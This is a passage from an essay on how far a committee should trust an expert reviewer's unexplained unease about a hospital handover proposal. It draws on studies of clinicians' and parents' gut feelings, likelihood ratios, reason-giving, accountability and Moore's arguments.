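The feelings did go with hospital admission, but they gave a doctor no information about it beyond what she already had from the wheeze and the ribs. If she counted both the signs and the feeling, she would be counting the same evidence twice. But where nobody has yet worked out which signs matter, a feeling that sums them up may be the only form in which anyone has the information, as it was for the neonatal nurses. Similarly, a reviewer's unease about the form adds nothing if it comes down to the trial ward's error figures, which the committee has already read, but it might add a good deal if it comes from something nobody has counted.

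The English result also has weaknesses. The researchers defined gut feeling loosely, and many clinicians probably reported one whenever a child looked ill. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the clinician had also rated the illness as mild, which is closer to the Belgian definition, they again found no clear link with admission, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a strong one. Treatment may also have hidden part of any link. Of the children who gave the clinician a gut feeling, 82 per cent got antibiotics, compared with 26 per cent of the others, and the drugs may have kept some of the first group out of hospital. Turnbull and colleagues doubt this, because other researchers have found that antibiotics do not reduce admissions for these infections. If they are right, clinicians prescribed many antibiotics because of a feeling that added little to what they could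 already see and hear.

### Worried parents

Even without medical training, parents come closer than most doctors to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition about what their own child is normally like. They see the child every day and find out quickly when they are wrong.

Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, describe what happened when a Melbourne health service began to use that knowledge. Schemes such as Martha's Rule in England let families demand an urgent review, but in Melbourne staff asked the parent or other caregiver, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate. Of the children whose caregiver said yes at least once, 6.9 per cent went into intensive care, compared with 1.8 per cent of the others.

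*Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, from the paediatric education website Don't Forget the Bubbles, gives fuller figures. Staff recorded at least one answer to that question in 24,239 children's visits, and caregivers said they were worried in 4,721. After the researchers allowed for age, urgency on arrival, abnormal vital signs and other factors, the odds of intensive care were still 1.72 times as high when a caregiver was worried. So the worry seems to have carried information that the monitors did not pick up, unlike the clinicians' feelings in England. However, the researchers did not allow for chronic illness, and staff were supposed to call for help when a caregiver said yes, so the worry itself may have sent some children to intensive care.

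In the 1,898 cases where the researchers could compare the timing of the worry with the first abnormal vital sign, the worry came first about 19 per cent of the time, typically by seven hours. Seven hours is a long time when a child has sepsis, but in the other four fifths of cases the worry came no earlier than the abnormal sign. Don't Forget the Bubbles also argues that families were selective, because only 4.7 per cent of all answers were "yes". That figure slightly overstates their selectivity, because staff asked each family about eight times on average, and nearly one family in five said yes at least once.

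### From a likelihood ratio to a risk

A likelihood ratio does not say how probable the bad outcome is. For that one also needs to know how common the outcome was to begin with. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio.

In Riga the risk of serious infection before anyone reported a feeling was about 28 per cent, so the odds were 28 to 72, or 0.39. A doctor's gut feeling multiplied those odds by 3.1, to 1.21, which is a probability of about 55 per cent. Suppose a family doctor's gut feeling also multiplies the odds by 3.1, but only 0.5 per cent of her patients are seriously ill, roughly the Belgian figure. The odds then rise from 0.005 to 0.0156, a probability of only about 1.5 per cent. She would raise more than sixty false alarms for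 every true one.

The same calculation works for the handover form, though with guessed numbers. Suppose that 5 per cent of the hospital's plans go badly wrong and that the reviewer's unease also has a ratio of 3.1. Her unease then raises the chance that this plan is bad to about 14 per cent. By the thresholds worked out earlier, that is enough to justify a quick second look, but it justifies stopping the plan only if approving a bad plan does more than about six times as much damage as losing a good one.

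The borrowed ratio of 3.1 is the weak point in that paragraph, because a ratio from one setting may be badly wrong in another. The four studies of children produced very different ratios. The last two ratios in the table are calculated from the counts and percentages the researchers reported.

| Study | Whose feeling, and where | Had the feeling when the outcome was serious | Had it when the outcome was not | Likelihood ratio |
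|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | Doctors in Belgian primary care, children who seemed mildly ill | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 |
| Urbane and colleagues | Doctors in a Latvian emergency department | 50% | 16% | 3.1 |
| Turnbull and colleagues | Doctors and nurses in English general practice | 38% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Mills and colleagues | Caregivers in Melbourne hospital care | 48% | 19% | 2.6 |

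These studies counted different outcomes and defined the feeling differently, so the table cannot be used to rank the clinicians' intuition. It does suggest that a feeling is more informative when people report it rarely. Belgian doctors had a feeling about 3 per cent of the children in their study, and English clinicians had one about 20 per cent. Familiarity with the child may also matter. Urbane and colleagues point out that the Riga doctors had usually never seen the child before, so they could not tell whether the behaviour was unusual for that child.

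The effect of setting is clearest when the same sign is compared across settings. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* (Harley, Latour and Schlapbach, 2019) reports that in Belgian primary care, a parent's statement that this illness was different from earlier ones had a likelihood ratio of about 14 for serious infection. In Riga the ratio for the same sign was 1.4, because 83 per cent of parents whose child had a serious infection said the illness was different, but so did 59 per cent of parents whose child did not. Most families who bring a child to a specialist hospital already think something unusual is going on, so hearing this from a parent does little to distinguish the very sick children from the rest.

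### Where a new proposal is familiar

A new proposal is the hardest case, because nobody has had feedback on it. No nurse at the hospital has worked for five years with written handovers alone. If the reviewer's unease is a verdict on the whole plan, her twenty years on the wards have not given her the practice she would need to make that verdict a skilled one.

Most new proposals, though, consist largely of old parts. The reviewer has watched tired nurses fill in forms at the end of a shift perhaps thousands of times. She has also seen, usually within a day, what happens when a colleague doesn't hear that a patient has stopped eating. Her feelings about those matters deserve some trust. She knows much less about whether the software will work with the pharmacy's system. She also may not know whether junior nurses will learn less over the years if they never hear senior ones talk through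 a patient, because such harm is slow and hard to trace to its cause.

Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually uneven across tasks, and call it *fractionated*. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at detecting fraud. When the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experience made people good at their work, nurses appeared on both his lists because they showed skill at some tasks and not others. Specialists often know a great deal about the short run, where they get plenty of feedback, and are then just as confident about the long run, where they get hardly any. A committee would do well to ask whether the reviewer is uneasy about the new form's first week or its fifth year.

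Trained intuition is limited in judging reforms, because a reform often changes the habits that the intuition depends on. Even familiar things may behave differently in a new setting. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost some of its heat shielding. They have seen many fires, but none in a building damaged like that. On the ward, the reviewer has learned from long experience that written notes are thin. But nurses may leave things out because they expect to mention them aloud ten minutes later. If the hospital abolished that conversation, the notes might get fuller, and the pattern she learned would no longer hold.

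Klein would add that experts are often good at noticing when a situation does not fit anything they know. Good physicians notice when symptoms match no familiar disease, and they search for the true diagnosis instead of guessing. The reviewer's unease may be of this kind. If so, she has better grounds for saying "this isn't like the changes we have made before" than "this will fail", and the proper response is to look more closely.

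But every new proposal, good or bad, is unfamiliar in some way. If the reviewer feels uneasy about every new plan, her unease will be as common with good plans as with bad ones, so its likelihood ratio will be 1. She would be like the Riga parents, most of whom said that the illness was different. If she has welcomed other novelties, such as electronic prescribing and a new rota, her dislike of the form is stronger evidence against it.

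Learning from proposals is harder than learning from patients, because the committee's decisions affect what the reviewer finds out. If the committee rejects every plan she dislikes, she never discovers which would have worked, and she may believe for years that her judgement is excellent. If it approves a plan over her objection and she runs it half-heartedly on her own ward, the plan may fail because of her, much as the physician's patients caught typhoid because of him. The Belgian researchers avoided part of this problem. They had doctors record the feeling at the time, and a panel that had not seen the doctors' notes later decided which children had been seriously ill. A hospital could do the same with its plans, although it might take years for enough of them to fail.

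The committee can ask the reviewer which part of the plan makes her uneasy, even if she can't say why. Her unease may grow when she pictures the night shift and disappear when she pictures the software. The committee would then know that she is judging the night shift, and could ask how often she has seen night shifts go wrong and whether she found out when they did.

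## Does having to give reasons make common sense harder to defend?

Asking the reviewer which part of the plan makes her uneasy probably does no harm, but asking her to justify the unease could do harm in three ways. People have few arguments ready for beliefs that everyone around them shares. When they have to justify a choice, they drift towards whatever is easiest to justify. And if their real grounds are hard to put into words, they may replace them with worse ones that are easier to state. But people who argue with each other also catch mistakes that each would have missed alone, and a committee that stopped asking for reasons would lose that benefit.

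### Beliefs that nobody has had to defend

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), give an extreme example of a belief that needs no defence: a person's belief that she exists. Most people are sure of this and never look for a reason. Philosophers still disagree about whether Descartes's argument for it, "I think, therefore I am", is any good, but nobody has stopped believing in their own existence as a result.

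People can easily lose confidence in an everyday belief they have never had to defend. In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied "cultural truisms", health beliefs so widely shared in America that their students had hardly ever heard anyone question them. One was that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students who had read nothing on the subject rated their agreement at about 12.6 on average on a 15-point scale. After reading an essay that attacked the belief, students averaged about 6.6. Reading arguments for the truism beforehand helped very little. Students who had first seen a few objections with answers to them still averaged about 10 after the attack.

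These students were confident but had no practice giving reasons. The reviewer's colleagues are in much the same position, because nurses at the hospital have always talked to each other at the end of a shift and have never had to say why. The manager had to write a case for the form before the committee would consider it. If he has a folder of arguments and the defenders of the old handover have none, that is partly because only he was asked for them.

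But another of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis. Health authorities later stopped mass X-rays of healthy people because the X-rays found too few cases to be worth the trouble. So when people give up a belief at the first challenge, we can't tell from that alone whether the belief was sound but they had never practiced defending it, or whether it had survived only because nobody challenged it.

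### The option that is easiest to justify

Suppose the committee has to choose between a twenty-minute spoken handover, which rarely misses anything, and the form, which takes almost no time but misses more. Then someone proposes a forty-minute handover at each patient's bedside. Nobody wants it, but it makes the twenty-minute version look moderate, and some members may now vote for that version because they can say they chose the middle option, even though they have learned nothing new about patients.

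Marketing researchers call this the *compromise effect*. A likely explanation, given in *Context Effects without Context* (2005), is that people who don't know which of two qualities matters more may find an option that combines both the easiest to justify. People also show an *attraction effect*, becoming keener on an option when someone adds another that is clearly inferior to it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that both effects tended to be stronger in people who expected to justify their decisions to others. If these people had been thinking harder about what they wanted, one would expect an irrelevant extra option to sway them less.

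In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argue that people look for reasons to settle difficult choices. In one of their examples, two parents seek custody of a child. Parent A is average in every respect. Parent B has a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. When one group was asked which parent should have the child, 64 per cent chose Parent B, and when another group was asked which parent should be denied the child, 55 per cent also chose Parent B. If the two groups had judged the parents alike, those figures would have added up to about 100. They added up to more because Parent B gives people more reasons both for and against awarding custody.

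Like Parent B, a new proposal often has a striking benefit and some striking risks, while the existing practice is unremarkable. In that case, the same committee will say more in the proposal's favour if the chair asks "why should we adopt this?" than if the chair asks "why should we turn it down?", which is a reason to ask both questions.

It also means that having to give reasons does not always make common sense harder to defend. In many organisations the conventional choice is the easiest to justify, because people are rarely blamed for doing what other hospitals do. A manager who fears criticism may therefore keep the spoken handover, whether or not it works well.

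### Reasons that replace the real ones

In the best-known experiment on giving reasons, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams but before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The second group agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the students who had explained their opinions of the jams, the correlation was 0.11.

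Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students to choose among university courses. Some first analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Rating everything seems to have made the courses look more alike. Hospitals and companies often ask reviewers to score a proposal on a long list of criteria, hoping to make their judgement more careful, but this result gives some reason to doubt that scoring has this effect.

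Timothy Wilson argues that people often don't know why they feel as they do, so when asked, they give whatever reasons come to mind and sound plausible. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who likes a painting by Monet. When asked why, she finds it easiest to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. She may then decide she doesn't like the painting much after all.

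Something similar could happen to the reviewer. Suppose the form really bothers her because nobody can ask it questions, but she hasn't realised this yet. When the chair presses her, she says the form has no box for the patient's mood, because that is at least a definite fault. The manager adds a box. Everyone else agrees that he has met her objection, and she may well agree too.

The jam study has weaknesses and is much more famous than its size deserves. In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a book extract in The MIT Press Reader, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have been confusing one jam with another. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after each tasting and agreed with the experts better, but such a small group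 proves very little. Newell and Shanks also observe that expert tasters have a vocabulary for what they taste. The experts whose ratings counted as correct could probably have explained them, so the students' trouble may have come from lacking the words rather than from giving reasons.

Wilson and colleagues concede a more basic problem, that there is nothing wrong with liking a jam experts dislike, so they tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three of humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students first wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and then every student chose one to take home. Twenty of the 21 students who had not analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had.

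About three and a half weeks later, the researchers telephoned the students and asked whether they had hung the poster up, whether they meant to keep it and how much they liked it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. They had liked their posters as much as the others did when they chose them, so the regret seems to have come later, perhaps as the reasons faded and their original taste returned. This is better evidence than the jam study because each student set her own standard. But the experiment was small, the group that ran it included both of the jam researchers, and a poster is more a matter of taste than a hospital handover is. It would be worth having independent researchers repeat both studies with several hundred people.

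People who know a subject well seem less likely to change their minds when they analyse their reasons. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which this analysis changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot, because their reasons mostly agreed with what they already thought. If the same holds here, the experienced reviewer could list her reasons fairly safely, and the accountant who vaguely likes the old handover is the member most likely to talk himself out of a sound opinion. However, people who know a lot about politics usually talk about it a lot, whereas a nurse can know a lot about handovers without ever discussing them.

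### Would it be better to stop thinking?

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argue that unconscious thought can handle much more information than conscious thought, so people should make better complex decisions after a spell of distraction than after conscious deliberation. In their most famous experiment, from 2006, people read about the features of four imaginary cars, then either thought about the cars for a few minutes or solved anagrams. Among the distracted people, 60 per cent chose the best car, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought about the cars, which is the rate expected from picking at random. Each group had about twenty people, so the difference amounts to about seven people.

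Other researchers got mixed results. In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues therefore ran a much larger test under the conditions that the theory's supporters had recommended. Each of 399 students made one choice after thinking and another after a word-search puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking and 61.9 per cent after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

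Nieuwenstein and colleagues then pooled 61 published results, including their own. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 12 significantly favoured distraction, and 4 favoured thinking. The 12 came from small studies. Distraction had a slight average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but this fell to 0.018 once the researchers corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished.

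Some later results have been more favourable. Garrison and Handley (2017), in *Not Merely Experiential*, had 319 students read about three possible roommates. Students who were distracted rated the roommates more accurately than those who deliberated, but were no better at choosing one. In a second experiment, with 136 people, those who had the goal of solving a logic problem while they did a distracting task later did better on the problem than those without that goal. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, tested 822 people in three experiments. Distraction beat deliberation in the first experiment, in only one of three distraction conditions in the second, and not at all in the third. People in the second experiment who gave their judgement immediately did about as well as everyone else.

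The evidence is no better for doctors. Vadillo and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined the available studies of medical decisions and found no significant benefit from distraction. If anything, it seemed to help novices and hinder experts, the reverse of what the theory's supporters had expected. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) concludes that the theory has "little to no empirical support". That may be slightly too harsh a judgment of the later experiments, but the reviewer would be unwise to defend her objection by saying she had slept on it.

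Deliberation did not do well in these studies either. Nieuwenstein and colleagues let students think for as long as they liked, and the students took 23 seconds on average. In one of the medical studies, the typical doctor took seven seconds. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people make up their minds while reading, and that neither a puzzle nor three minutes' thought changes much afterwards. If that is true of the reviewer, her judgement depends mostly on what she knew before she read the plan.

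Newell and Shanks go further and deny that any decision-making goes on below awareness. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that this understates the evidence, and that what people know is likely to differ from what they can report. Both sides can agree that distraction doesn't help. A nurse could still recognise trouble from cues she cannot name, even if her mind does nothing useful with them overnight.

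### Arguing alone and arguing together

Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and for judging their attempts at persuasion. They reject the usual view in psychology that people reason to correct their intuitions and reach better conclusions by themselves. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but others may lie or be mistaken, so listeners consider how far they trust the speaker and check the message against what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still convince them by starting from something they accept and showing that the conclusion follows.

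The theory fits the reviewer's situation well, since she wouldn't need an argument if the committee trusted her completely. Nagel (2013) notes in *The social value of reasoning* that in about a quarter of the world's languages, the grammar requires speakers to mark how they know what they are saying, for instance by seeing it, inferring it or hearing it from someone. According to the linguist Peggy Speas, no language has such a marker for a gut feeling. One reason may be that a listener can often look at the evidence behind an inference, such as the broken bottles on the lawn after a party, but can only decide whether to trust a feeling.

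If people reason in order to persuade, they should be good at finding arguments for their own side and bad at finding arguments against it. Mercier and Sperber cite considerable evidence that people who reason about an intuition tend to rationalise it instead of correcting it. So the reviewer will probably gain little accuracy by thinking hard about her reasons on her own, and may only become more certain. The same is true of the manager, who thought about his plan alone for months.

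Arguing with other people is different, because each person looks for the faults that the others have missed. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported an example in 1998, using a logic puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are given a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and see cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7. They must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

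Only 3 of the 32 students who worked alone (9 per cent) solved the problem, compared with 15 of the 20 groups of five or six students. At the solo success rate, only about four groups in ten would have included someone who already knew the answer, so copying alone would not explain the groups' results. The students seem to have worked some of it out by arguing.

This result is encouraging for a committee, but the puzzle has an answer that anyone can check once somebody explains it, and a handover policy doesn't. A group also needs somebody who disagrees. If every member already likes the form, they will mostly give one another more reasons to like it. If an uneasy reviewer keeps quiet because she has no argument, the group loses the only person with a motive to look for faults.

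Asking for reasons doesn't get rid of intuition. Mercier and Sperber point out that people must ultimately see intuitively that a conclusion follows from its premises, and that they find some arguments strong and others weak without being able to say why. So a chair who calls the manager's case convincing is also reporting an intuition.

### Being answerable to somebody

In psychology, *accountability* means expecting that you may have to justify your views to someone else. In experiments from 1983, Philip Tetlock found that people in this position tended to move towards their audience's opinion if they knew what it was. If they didn't know, they thought about the question in a more complex way, apparently because they had to prepare for objections from any direction.

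Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also works best when the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how people reached a judgement than which one they reached, and is entitled to ask for their reasons. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) later set out a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

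Real organisations often fall short of these conditions. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies considered an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other studies that linked accountability to wasted resources, flawed appraisals of employees' work and more stereotyping by age.

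The hospital's chair could easily ask for reasons in the wrong way. If he says he likes the form and then asks the reviewer to explain herself, she knows what he wants to hear. If he asks after she has voted against it, she has a position to protect. He would do better to tell all the members, before they read the plan, that he will ask each of them how they reached their view, and to withhold his own view until they have answered.

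*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that support judging people by how they make decisions rather than by how those decisions turn out, though it also notes blind spots in that research. This standard is hard to apply to someone who relies on an unexplained feeling, because she can't describe much of her process. She can say that she read the plan twice, pictured a night shift and has no quarrel with the manager. Beyond that, the committee can only look at how her earlier judgements turned out.

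### When silence counts against an objection

Whether the committee should hold the reviewer's silence against her depends on how often people with good grounds can state them. Likelihood ratios apply to silence as they do to gut feelings. With the invented figures used earlier, her unease raised the chance that the plan was bad from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Suppose she is uneasy about the software. People can usually explain a software problem, so perhaps 90 per cent of those uneasy about a bad plan can give a plausible reason, compared with 20 per cent of those uneasy about a good one. Silence is then eight times as common among those uneasy about a good plan (80 per cent against 10 per cent). Her silence therefore lowers the chance that this plan is bad to about 2 per cent, and the committee can reasonably approve it.

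If she is uneasy about what nurses tell each other at the end of a shift, the figures might be 30 per cent and 20 per cent, because even people who are right about this can seldom say why. Her failure to give a reason then makes little difference to the chance that the plan is bad, which stays at about 12 per cent. That is still above the 10 per cent threshold for a quick second look when the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. A committee that ignored every unexplained objection would discard mostly mistaken ones in the first case, but in the second it would discard nearly three quarters of the warnings about bad plans.

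A stated reason isn't necessarily a good sign either. If people with bad grounds can give a reason as easily as people with good ones, the committee learns nothing from the fact that someone gave one, and it has to examine the reason itself. The same applies to the manager's reasons for the form.

If the reviewer still can't explain her objection after a week, the committee should count that against her more heavily than it counted her silence at the meeting. At the meeting she had a few minutes to explain a feeling that took twenty years to form, and many people with good grounds would have failed. More of them would succeed if they had a week and a colleague to argue with.

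## Should an argument you cannot answer change your mind?

Suppose the manager comes back a month later with a much better case. He has read the research on handovers and can answer every objection raised. After an hour, the reviewer has no arguments left against the form, but she still thinks something is wrong with it. This looks stubborn, because if his argument is valid and she can't fault any of its premises, it seems she ought to accept the conclusion.

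The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks it would often be a mistake to change your mind whenever you can't answer an argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay from 2013 that he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer who proposed a revised version of ancient history. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to the rebuttals. He went on to read other crackpots, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, while another traced it to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Most of these theories had to be false, yet all of them had convinced him, so he decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

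He calls this attitude *epistemic learned helplessness*. Someone who has it knows that a clever speaker could talk them into almost anything in some field, so they stop treating feeling convinced as a reason to believe.

### What being convinced is worth

Being convinced is a sign, like a doctor's gut feeling, and its strength can be measured by a likelihood ratio. Suppose true claims convince a listener 90 per cent of the time and false claims convince him 60 per cent of the time. The ratio is 1.5, so hearing a convincing argument for a claim he thought 5 per cent likely should raise his estimate to only about 7 per cent. A better judge, convinced by 90 per cent of true claims but only 10 per cent of false ones, should go from 5 per cent to 32. If true and false claims convince someone equally often, the ratio is 1 and he should not change his estimate, which is how Alexander describes himself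 on ancient history.

The first listener learns more when an argument fails to convince him than when it succeeds. Arguments fail to convince him for 10 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones, so after a failure the 5 per cent probability he gave the claim should fall to 1.3 per cent. People who are easy to persuade can therefore learn a good deal from arguments that don't convince them.

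These figures look dramatic because the claim was improbable to begin with, and the manager's plan isn't. But even a weak sign can matter when a decision is close. On the invented numbers used earlier, the reviewer's unease raised the chance that the plan was bad from 5 per cent to about 14. If a good plan would come with a convincing case 90 per cent of the time and a bad plan 60 per cent, the manager's new case lowers that chance to just under 10 per cent, about the point where a quick second look stops being worthwhile.

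But the manager is unlikely to have come back with a case he expected to fail. When LessWrong readers discussed *Epistemic learned helplessness*, which Alexander wrote under the pen name Yvain, in 2013, several pointed out that people usually hear about an unorthodox idea only if someone has found a good argument for it. Ordinary defenders of an accepted view, meanwhile, have seldom looked up the evidence. One commenter believed in plate tectonics but expected to lose a debate with someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking, because that person would have studied the arguments. If every plan that reaches the committee comes with a persuasive case, a persuasive case for this plan is no evidence that it is good.

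Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and reserves helplessness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. The reviewer's twenty years on the wards are the best reason to take her unease seriously, but they also make her a good judge of arguments about wards, so her failure to find a fault in one is stronger evidence that it is sound than a layman's would be. By Alexander's standard, she has a better excuse for ignoring an argument about software. She may also need time, because she can fail to answer an argument within an hour without having understood it. Another LessWrong commenter thought people should believe arguments they understand, but warned that accepting every argument they can't counter would leave them open to manipulation.

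### Rejecting a premise without knowing which

The philosopher G. E. Moore offers her a different defence, which does not require her to think badly of her own judgement. In a lecture in 1939 he held up his two hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that at least two things exist outside the mind. Philosophers have since drawn a general method from this, which Scarfone (2020), in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, sets out in three lines:

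1. If the surprising claim is true, then some commonsense claim is false.
2. But the commonsense claim is true.
3. So the surprising claim is false.

This form of argument is valid, and it works even against an argument that nobody can fault. Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher, argued that nothing moves, and philosophers still disagree about exactly where his arguments go wrong. But things do move, so at least one of his premises must be false or one of his steps must fail, and we can reasonably be sure of this without knowing which.

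The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises taken together. Anyone who is 99 per cent sure that the conclusion is false must therefore think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that all the premises are true. If each premise looks good to them, they have to give something up. Moore would have them give up whatever they are less sure of, and almost everyone is surer that things move than of any abstract principle about infinity.

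Critics call this dogmatic, and some say it begs the question. Doulas (2026), in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, uses newly discovered lecture notes to show that Moore distinguished two kinds of begging the question. In the unimportant kind, the conclusion simply repeats a premise. In the important kind, a person could not know a premise without already knowing the conclusion. His example of a bad argument was that God exists because the Bible says so, whatever the Bible says is true, and God inspired the Bible. Nobody could know that God inspired the Bible without first knowing that God exists. But Moore thought he could refute "nothing has shape" by pointing to his desk, because he could see the desk's shape without first establishing that some things have shapes.

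Moore's proof with the hands is harder to defend, since most commentators think that trusting one's eyes about a hand already assumes an outside world. Doulas notes that Moore left the requirement of independent knowledge out of the 1939 lecture, and argues that Moore had come to doubt it.

The reviewer can use Moore's test. Suppose the manager's argument implies that patients lose nothing when nurses stop talking to each other, but she remembers a night when someone caught a wrong dose by asking a question at handover. Her knowledge of that event doesn't depend on whether the form is a good idea, so she may conclude that something in his argument is wrong. If her only objection is that the form must lose something because it is a bad plan, she is begging the question.

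She may still fail to persuade him. In *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, a French translation of his paper on Moore's proof, James Pryor argues that the reasoning can give Moore himself more justification for believing in the outside world, even though it is a poor way to convince someone who doubts it.

Scarfone is less generous. Once the prosecution has produced strong evidence, the defence can't simply repeat that a defendant is presumed innocent. Similarly, a commonsense claim starts with some support, but once an argument undermines that support, anyone who wants to use the claim against the argument has to find more. Scarfone is criticising philosophers who reject the view that nothing is morally wrong by insisting that some things are, but the point also applies in the hospital. Suppose the manager argues that nurses enjoy the talk as a break, and would feel uneasy about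 losing it whether or not it helped patients. He is challenging the reviewer's confidence itself, so she can't answer him by saying how confident she is. The remembered dose would still help her, because a liking for breaks doesn't explain it.

Moore's method is also only as strong as the commonsense claim it relies on. "Things move" is about as certain as anything can be, but a good trial could easily overturn "Nurses should hand over in person".

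### Why long arguments are fragile

The manager's case depends on at least five claims. The trial ward was typical, a month was long enough to reveal any problems, tired nurses will fill in the form properly, the nurses coming on will read it, and the twenty minutes saved will go to patients. Suppose the committee thinks each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, and that whether one is true has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are true is

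0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35 per cent. So a reviewer can find every step convincing and still have good reason to doubt that they are all correct.

However, the claims may well be connected. If the ward was typical and its nurses filled in the form properly, other nurses probably will too. If five claims are each 90 per cent likely, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two can be false together, to 90 per cent, if they are either all true or all false.

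When a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true. The saved minutes might not go to patients, but the form could be worth having because nurses would get home on time. If the five claims together would be enough to make the plan good, the 59 per cent chance that all five are true is the minimum chance that the plan is good. If the plan also has an even chance of being good when at least one claim is false, its overall chance is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80 per cent. An objector who finds one doubtful premise therefore weakens the argument without showing that the plan is bad.

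A missing premise is more dangerous because nobody has estimated its probability. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an example in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for it to be worth paying to have one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival, and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. Multiplied together, ten such probabilities give between 0.1 and 11 per cent, which may be high enough to justify paying for a chance at a second life. But if one condition really had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked a condition that unlikely, the result would be too high by a factor of many thousands.

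### One long argument or several short ones

Karnofsky calls Hanson's method *sequence thinking*. A sequence thinker builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A *cluster thinker* looks at the decision from several points of view, works out what each one implies, and limits how much any uncertain one can affect the conclusion.

His example is a choice between charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and charity B, which funds research that might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then reduces each estimate for doubt. He halves charity A's figure for optimistic evidence and halves it again for possible incompetence, leaving a quarter. He cuts charity B's figure by 95 per cent for speculation, then cuts what remains by 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn for other doubts,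 leaving one part in 8,000. Charity B still wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times charity A's, which it could easily be if the estimate counts all the future inhabitants of space.

A cluster thinker counts charity B's higher total as one shaky point in its favour. They still choose charity A, because it has a good estimate that is unlikely to be badly wrong, it is a better organisation, experts support it, and its type of work has a better record. Karnofsky would give an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

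Making bigger deductions may not be enough. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine someone who is drunk and has thought of a clever reason to jump from a height. That person could try to allow for being drunk, but would be choosing the allowance with the same impaired mind. A limit that no reasoning can override is safer. Sober people face a similar problem, because anyone who guesses the value of space colonisation is also guessing how wrong that guess might be.

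He adds that mistakes in long arguments tend to favour action, because people overlook more of the ways a plan could fail than of the ways it could succeed. Good forecasting systems also combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate. This last point supports him less than it seems to, because a forecaster wants to be close to the truth on average, while a decision-maker may care far more about a few cases where a mistake would be disastrous.

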